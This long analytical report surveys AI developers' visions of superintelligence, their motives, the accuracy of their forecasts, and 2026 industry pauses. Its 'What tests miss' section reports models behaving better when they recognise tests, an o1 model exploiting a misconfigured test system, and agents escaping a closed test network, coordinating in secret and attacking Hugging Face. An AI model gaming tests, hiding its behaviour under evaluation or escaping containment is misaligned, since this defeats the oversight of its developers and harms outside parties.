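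Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AI mainly as a tool for science. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, a stricter test than OpenAI's, which focuses on economically valuable work. He gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. He told The Guardian in 2025 that the change it brings would be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. Like Amodei, he thinks AI could help cure all diseases, possibly within a decade. His two main worries are that bad actors will misuse AI and that people will lose control of systems that act on their own.

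Hassabis has been more cautious than some of his colleagues about self-improvement, because in the natural sciences an AI must wait for real experiments. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's tools for software developers, said in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of self-improvement.

Elon Musk gives earlier dates and worse odds. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all people together by 2030 or 2031. He expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years, with a "universal high income" for everyone. He has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would protect people because they are interesting. This is only a hope,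 because an AI could find people interesting and still take away their control over their own lives.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella mostly avoids talk of superintelligence. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the real test. At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. He sets no date for reaching that growth rate. His main worry is that people will stop letting the industry use so much electricity unless AI visibly improves things like health and education.

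Microsoft has its own superintelligence team, led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In November 2025 he said the team would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, that work within limits that people set.

### Meta's two accounts

In a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was now in sight. He said Meta would give everyone their own, to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts from the output. He expected glasses that see and hear what their wearer does to become people's main computers. Meta sells such glasses, so this part of the letter also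 promotes its products.

Nine months later, just after Meta had raised its spending plans, analysts asked Zuckerberg how the money would turn into products. Business Standard reported that he said Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, only a sense of the general shape, and conceded that his answers might be unfulfilling. He was less confident describing the business that would pay for the next era of human history than describing the era itself, though few companies can plan products precisely when the technology changes every few months.

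Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave a much darker account in November 2026. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that he expects AI to outperform the best people in nearly every field, because intelligence no longer limits it. He thinks the remaining limits are specialist know-how, experiments and the work of connecting AI to other systems. He doubts that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and he rejects any "handover" of society to AI.

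A mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Wang reasoned that AI research is easier than that, so AI will soon automate it. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when he wrote. Even if it is correct, a task that is easier for people isn't always easier for machines. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but AI researchers must choose between experiments without knowing which will work.

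The next day Wang added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote that Zuckerberg had called on every laboratory, including Meta's, to devote most of its computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement. Doing so would reduce the danger Wang describes, and would also suit Meta because it has billions of users.

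### Where the accounts agree and what they leave out

| Developer | What it expects or hopes to build | When | Who benefits | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI, able to speed up all science | 2027–2028 if scaling continues | Everyone, with government help | Loss of control, weapons, tyranny, lasting job loss |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher, then superintelligence | March 2028, then perhaps by 2035 | Everyone, through cheap access | Superintelligence nobody can control, lost jobs |
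| Google DeepMind | AGI with every human cognitive ability | Even odds by 2030 | Patients and scientists, then everyone | Misuse, loss of control |
| xAI | AI smarter than all people together | 2030 or 2031 | Everyone, through a high income | The end of humanity |
| Microsoft | Useful AI, with superintelligence for particular problems | No date | Businesses and the wider economy | The public turns against AI |
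| Meta | A personal superintelligence | "In sight" | Individuals | People hand control to AI |

The companies' predicted dates conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. The same course of development could produce an automated researcher in 2028 and a system that outthinks all of humanity in 2031. The benefits each company promises also match what it sells. OpenAI sells subscriptions and promises cheap access, Microsoft sells to businesses and promises economic growth, and Meta sells devices to individuals and promises individual power. Each company's idea of a good future includes a large market for its own products, though that doesn't make the promises insincere.

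Wang and Amodei also seem to disagree about how much choice anyone has. In January Amodei called the coming test of humanity "inevitable", and in November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. Yet Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable". These positions are compatible if powerful AI will arrive anyway but people can still decide how much of its development to automate. Wang's statement is consistent with that view too, since he wants the industry to choose a different path and hasn't called for it to stop.

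The companies are more specific about what AI will be able to do than about what will happen afterwards. Musk doesn't explain who would pay for the universal high income or set its level. Wang wants everyone to have more agency but doesn't say what would give a worker bargaining power once AI does the job better. Zuckerberg doesn't explain in his letter how people would earn the money to pursue their goals.

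The most detailed proposal is in Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He suggested taking 2.5% of the value of large companies every year in shares, taxing private land at the same rate, and dividing the proceeds among all American adults. He estimated that each would get about $13,500 a year within a decade. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would contribute about $21 billion in shares a year, or $85 for each of the 250 million adults he assumed. Altman has since floated the idea of giving everyone a share of computing power, which would help only people who could use it profitably or sell it to someone who could.

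Giving people an income doesn't determine who holds power, either. Workers today can strike, and governments need their taxes and often their cooperation. If AI did most of the work, workers would have less influence over both employers and governments. Amodei comes closest to addressing this when he warns that a government with an army of automated drones could give unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons. Whether the AI's owners should face similar oversight is a harder question for a company whose founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

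### Are the warnings sincere?

AI developers began warning about the technology before they had products to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

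Big Technology based its profile of Amodei on more than two dozen interviews with him and people who know him. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that was 50% fatal, and within four years a new treatment made it 95% curable. Amodei said it made him angry when people accused him of wanting to hold back progress. This history supports the sincerity of his hopes more directly than the sincerity of his fears, but it makes it less likely that indifference to the benefits leads him to exaggerate the danger.

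Some employees share the concern. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and that a colleague put the odds of extinction at more than 10%. The researcher who quit had little commercial reason to exaggerate, since the company was about to list its shares.

The companies' actions are more ambiguous. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That looks low for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of disaster at 25%, although some safety research needs more thought than computing. After the January essay, thezvi complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei admitted AI might kill everyone while staying committed to the race. Anthropic has since delayed training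 its next model by at least six weeks, a real but small sacrifice. People who sincerely believe in a danger can also persuade themselves that the course that makes them rich is the safest.

### Are they marketing?

When developers warn that their products are dangerously powerful, they are also claiming that the products are powerful. Amodei has been open about the commercial value of safety, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The Quartz article described his January essay as both a positioning statement and a threat assessment. Investors don't seem to have been deterred. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that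 caution can help the share price.

The warnings would seem a strange choice if they were only marketing. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation. In 2026 the US government made the company temporarily withdraw a model. Microsoft, which has sold software to large companies for decades and presumably knows what they like to hear, mostly avoids talk of extinction.

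The State of AI, a little-known news site, points out that Anthropic could warn about extinction for five years with little harm to its business because the warnings set it apart from rivals. But investors can sue over a prospectus, and that legal risk makes its factual admissions more credible, such as the admission that models may recognise safety tests. The risk adds less credibility to the extinction warning, because shareholders could not sue if the warning came true.

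### Are they an attempt to shape regulation?

Some of Amodei's rivals think he wants to shut out competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that safety rules would let the big laboratories write the law and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. If the required testing and audits cost $100 million a year, a company with Anthropic's revenue would spend about 0.1% of that revenue on them, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million would spend 20%.

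Anthropic openly tries to shape the law. It supported bills in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 it published its own legislative proposal and promised money to support it. The proposal would require outside experts to test models above a certain compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The threshold would exempt most start-ups. The requirement would most burden companies trying to join the leaders, and those companies are Anthropic's most important competitors.

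The proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which a company seeking only protection from rivals would be unlikely to request. A company sincerely concerned about safety would also want a law, because it loses less business by testing carefully when every competitor has to do the same. Support for regulation therefore can't settle whether the motive is safety or advantage. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down, but they may share his fears, his commercial interests, or both. A company campaigning for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be better evidence of its motive.

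### How all three can be true

Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on belief, marketing and regulation together. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, and he says customers and the media can have a similar effect. Laws can later require every company to adopt it. On this account, marketing spreads a sincere belief through the industry, and the strategy works best if Anthropic is also the leading company.

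Each step that would make AI safer also helps Anthropic, so its motives are almost impossible to separate from outside. But a company could exaggerate a danger to sell software and still turn out to be right about it. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a letter from the British politician Darren Jones, who wrote that people disagreed about whether the talk of danger reflected a threat to humanity or hype before share sales, but that governments had to step in either way.

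It is more useful for outsiders to ask which of the developers' claims they can check. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Securities law limits that choice for facts that matter to investors, but no comparable rule covers facts that matter mainly to other people.

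## How well the developers have foreseen their own technology

Developers have been better at forecasting roughly how much their models will improve overall than at forecasting which tasks the models will master, how they will act when nobody checks each step, or what social effects will follow from the way customers and employers use them. A developer may know the first without knowing the others, and each needs different evidence. Outsiders can't see what developers leave out of their reports, but they can check forecasts whose dates have passed.

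### From prediction error to useful ability

OpenAI made one of the most accurate forecasts in the field when it trained GPT-4. It fitted a scaling curve to smaller models and used the curve to forecast GPT-4's prediction error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast was accurate even though the smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

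The same report describes an ability for which the trend was misleading. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, in cases where the outcome went against those odds. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, which suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it got nearly every question right.

Prediction error is an average over every token in a text, while useful work often needs many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is:

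chance of success = p^n

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. The model's accuracy per step improves gradually, but someone who looks only at finished tasks sees its success rate rise suddenly from near zero. OpenAI saw a similar jump in 2020 with GPT-3. A version with 13 billion parameters got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, and the full version, with 175 billion, got about 80%.

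Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in models' abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that they mostly vanish if the test gives partial credit. Forecasters can track the smoother partial-credit score, but customers have little use for a program that is 95% correct, so forecasters also need to predict how often a model will complete the whole task. A small error in the partial-credit forecast can make that prediction badly wrong. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, a forecaster who is off by half a percentage point per step either way will predict a success rate of 22% or 61% instead of 37%.

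METR avoids some of this difficulty by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic used such figures in June 2026. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024, a later Claude model managed 90-minute tasks a year after that, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in 2026. Anthropic said the time horizon was doubling every four months and forecast that, if the trend held, models could do tasks that take a person days in 2026 and weeks in 2027.

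Across those three figures, the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so it didn't double at a steady rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning (further training on tasks with a score), and that share can't keep growing once it is large.

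Nobody can yet say which forecast was better, because METR's tasks are too short. METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview worked for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure. The main measure of overall progress reached that limit just as the forecasts based on it reached their target dates. Even tests with longer tasks would not settle what a model can do in each field, since one that can do two weeks of programming may be unable to do two weeks of a lawyer's work.

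### What tests miss

A model that can find flaws in software can report them to the owner or use them to break in. Developers test models to learn which they will do, but the tests are a good guide only if a model acts the same way outside them. Anthropic has admitted to investors that models may behave better when they recognise a test, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Hindustan Times reported.

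The size of the problem depends on how often models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet the model would misbehave about 1,000 times over a million real tasks. If the model never recognised a test, the developer would still have a 37% chance of missing the fault. Running more tests would help in both cases, but much less with the model that recognises most of them.

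Anthropic also warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after release. A tester has to think of an ability before testing for it. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised an already released OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. The discovery helped lead to today's reasoning models. This ability was harmless, but a dangerous one could stay hidden in the same way.

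AI agents can surprise their developer even during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents on a network that was supposed to be closed. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to get out and broke into Hugging Face. Hindustan Times reported that they were looking for answers to the test. METR investigated and, in an August report, said it thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

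Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. When other developers searched their records, Anthropic found that its agents had also broken out of a test environment, and Google and Meta reported cases too. The companies learned about these escapes only after they had happened.

Researchers had foreseen this kind of behaviour, though. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and several colleagues described systems that raise their score without doing what their designers intended. OpenAI reported a mild case in September 2024, when its o1 model was given a broken hacking exercise and used a badly configured part of the test system to get the answer directly. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that agents might look for a way around a test, but it did not foresee that hundreds would do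 so together and attack another company.

The incident is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks. But the failures weren't confined to one test. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months. OpenAI disclosed some of them itself, but outside researchers and Australia's prime minister first made others public.

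### What happens outside the laboratory

A correct forecast of what AI will be able to do can still lead to a wrong forecast of its effect on society. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years. But in 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose examinations and take legal responsibility for the result. Cheaper or faster readings can also lead doctors to order more scans.

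OpenAI made the opposite mistake with ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that some employees had bet on how many people would use it by the end of its first weekend, and that OpenAI had prepared enough servers for 100,000 users. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. OpenAI knew the technology well, since the model was only slightly better than one it had already been selling for months, but it misjudged how much people would like a free and simple way to talk to the model.

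Amodei's best-known social forecast is that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that this could happen within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. The forecast is still open, since that period runs until May 2030. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) quotes him calling himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast". Someone who accepts his view of the technology could still reject the jobs forecast, because it also depends on whether employers reorganise their work, whether lower prices create more demand and what governments do.

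### Forecasts with dates

The table compares some of the developers' dated forecasts with what happened. The last column names who reported each outcome, because few of these forecasts have had an independent judge.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Result | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: at most 100,000 ChatGPT users in the first weekend | November 2022 | A million in five days | Far too low | OpenAI |
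| Musk: AI smarter than any person by about the end of 2025 | April 2024 | In January 2026 he gave 2026 or 2027 | Too early | Musk's new date |
| Zuckerberg: AI that can do a mid-level engineer's job in 2025 | January 2025 | In July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected | Probably too early | Zuckerberg |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too early | Anthropic |
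| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | In June 2026 Amodei gave another year or two | Open, but slipping | Amodei's new date |
| Anthropic: tenfold growth in a year | For 2026 | About ninefold by October | Nearly right | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: an AI research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | OpenAI announced one that month | Met, on its own definition | OpenAI |

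At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei forecast a world "where AI is writing 90% of the code" by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all of it by March 2026. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. In May 2026, Anthropic's own count was "more than 80%". The company would probably have said so if it had passed 90%, so the forecast seems to have been at least eight months too early even at Anthropic, which adopts its own tools sooner than most companies do.

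He was still right about something few people believed. Claude had written very little of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so anyone who forecast slow change would have been much further off. Many of the developers' capability forecasts have similarly been right about the direction but too early on the date.

Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in a year, which is about 78% a quarter if growth is steady. The plan looks accurate for the year as a whole, but growth was faster than that in the first quarter and slower in the third. Amodei said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual pace in the first quarter, which means they roughly tripled in three months. In the third quarter, according to thezvi, revenue rose by only 45%, a pace of about 4.4 times a year.

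This slowdown doesn't show in the yearly figures because they still include the first quarter's surge. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier (up 1,368%), and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put the latest quarter at about 12 times. The run rate was about $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $81 billion at the end of October, so it needs to reach about $90 billion by the end of December for the forecast to hold. thezvi quotes someone who bet against tenfold growth in the run rate and at one point thought he had lost his money, but now gives himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning.

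Anthropic could plan for another tenfold year by extending its growth trend, without a theory of AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts the company's longer-term growth at about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI. thezvi attributes the third quarter's slowdown partly to complaints about several Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. The slowdown had little to do with how fast the technology was advancing. A developer can predict its own technical progress well and still misjudge its sales because it doesn't know what its rivals are about to release.

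Whether OpenAI met its goal of building an AI research intern depends on how "intern" is defined. Sam Altman set the goal in October 2025. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal, defining the intern as a system that does well-specified research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't make the claim false, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements, so meeting the goal on time is modest evidence of foresight.

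The executives in the table mostly expected AI to gain new abilities sooner than it did. OpenAI in 2022 and Anthropic in early 2026 expected fewer customers than they got, apparently underestimating demand for what AI could already do. The sample is small and over-represents forecasts that attracted attention, which are often the boldest. Nobody has collected all the developers' forecasts, including the dull ones that came true.

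### How outsiders did

Outside experts have more often underestimated progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts from people with good forecasting records. The best model at the time scored about 7% on a test of competition mathematics, and the forecasters expected 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, though by less, expecting 57% against an actual 68%.

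In a large 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists had estimated an 8.6% chance of this happening by then. The superforecasters, who knew less about AI, were further off, with an estimate of 2.3%.

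The institute's newer panels remain cautious. In a survey from spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. To count as AGI, AI had to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But those results don't prove the 2050 date wrong, because doing well on benchmarks is much easier than meeting this definition.

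*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, erred the other way. It describes month by month how automated research could lead to superintelligence. When Kokotajlo and co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something they expected after 12 months would take about 18.

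A comparison from November 2026 is more favourable to the scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi judges that AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This comparison looks at research speed inside one company, while the other averages many indicators across the industry in 2025. thezvi also notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the large developers, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic.

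### Whether Anthropic can see itself speeding up

Anthropic has found it hard to judge its own pace of research, although this should be the easiest thing for a developer to judge because it has all the records. Doubling the pace of progress meets the threshold in its safety policy only if, according to Zinner, three further conditions hold. The comparison must allow for the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Automation, and not just more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

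In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing. METR had already found that people judge their own speed badly. In its trial in early 2025, experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their task time by 24%. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed they had saved 20%. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating the gain.

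By August, Anthropic was reporting that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

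Anthropic then changed the prospectus twice in about two weeks. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it replaced "may imminently meet" with a statement that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Anthropic said that acceleration was hard to recognise in time partly because much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". A benchmark result, for example, shows how fast research was going when the model was being built, which may be months earlier.

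In between, METR published its own findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and thought AI was responsible for most of the speedup. A threshold of two falls well inside that interval, so even with 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR couldn't tell from the scores whether Anthropic was above or below it.

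METR also asked employees how much AI helped them, and those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, and some must come from parts of research that faster work can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. A manager who forecast progress from staff reports would have expected far too much.

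Outsiders can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner reports that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

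Anthropic could give METR its forecasts now and let METR publish them in a year, when they would no longer help a rival. Without something like that, the company will be able to say it foresaw whatever happens, and nobody outside the company will know whether it did.

### Do developers know more than everyone else?

People who trust the developers' forecasts point out that developers work with models nobody else has seen. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which let its staff see what was coming four months early. METR examined results from three more unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi argues that the released models alone could suggest that the recent gains came from one unusually large jump, but that the unreleased ones make this hard to believe.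 On this view, METR's report surprised outsiders because they had discounted what insiders had been saying for months.

This argument is good for the next few months but much weaker for 2030, because seeing new models four months early reveals little about what will happen four years later. Access also did not help OpenAI foresee what its agents would do to Hugging Face. Some outsiders have forecast well without access. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an essay that anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. To show that access gives them better foresight, developers would need to record forecasts with an independent body before each training run and then beat outsiders answering the same questions from public data.

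One reason to think nobody can know where AI leads is that the experts with the most information were unsure. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it was unclear whether today's methods could give a model the judgement to choose its own research problems. It described possible futures ranging from a stall to AI that builds its own successors. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it tracks has slowed yet, but growth can look the same whether or not it is about to slow.

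The claim that "nobody can know" is too strong if taken literally. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's prediction error, and Anthropic made a good revenue plan for the year by extending a trend. The claim fits AI's behavior and social effects much better. It would hold if developers and outsiders kept missing by similar amounts in both directions, and if their stated ranges were too narrow. For example, results should fall outside about a fifth of the ranges that forecasters expect to be right 80% of the time. If results fell outside half of them, the forecasters were overconfident.

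Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks developers misunderstand where the technology is heading. In 2023 he argued that a language model has some chance of making an error at every token, so the chance that its answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with length. With an error rate of 1%, a 1,000-token answer would stay correct about 0.004% of the time. Models now write correct programs much longer than that, because their errors aren't independent and they can often correct their mistakes.

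LeCun's broader objection has held up better. In September 2026, he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, which he thinks requires systems that learn how the physical world works. Most of the evidence of rapid progress comes from code, mathematics and other tasks with clear goals. Even METR's finding about Anthropic concerns "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An AI could excel at such tasks and still be unable to run a factory. LeCun now has his own company building the kind of system he recommends, so he, like the developers, has a commercial interest in this dispute.

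Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, also doubts the business forecasts. thezvi quotes him saying that there isn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections. He can point to Musk's missed date, Amodei's early one and forecasts of powerful AI that keep being pushed back. Some forecasts can't be proven wrong because they give no date. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's statement of 30 November that AI can't yet build its successor "but it may be capable of it in the near future".

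The critics have also been wrong. In January 2022, LeCun said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that March, a year before GPT-4. The charge of exaggeration is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" at the company.

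Marcus has made at least one forecast that could clearly be proved wrong. He bet Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight or more of ten tasks the two had drawn up. The tasks include writing long programs without bugs, following the plot of a new film and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage gave Marcus odds of ten to one, which makes sense only if Brundage was at least 91% sure he would win.

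## Why companies that ask for a slower pace keep going

A developer that can't predict what its next model will do has good reason to build it more slowly. During 2026, the heads of several large developers said so publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for a few weeks, but neither stopped everything, and their suppliers kept building.

### From a dropped pledge to a delayed model

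Since 2023, Anthropic's safety policy had committed it never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that commitment in February, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued. The new policy promises openness and safety efforts that match those of rivals.

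In June, Anthropic said that for it to pause, several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. In a similar statement quoted by Lawfare, the company expects to slow down or pause if others do so "in a verifiable manner". Nobody can yet verify that other developers have slowed down or paused, so Anthropic could support a pause with little risk of having to carry one out. But a company that sincerely wanted a pause would set the same terms if it shared Kaplan's view that one company stopping by itself achieves nothing.

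Kaplan also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

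The summer's pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week hold on the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

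Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, under which drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the developers had no formal agreement. Without one, a company that slows down risks being overtaken.

In January, Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown of AI "fundamentally untenable", but on 12 September he asked for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He also thought extra time had become more useful, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI, whereas an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

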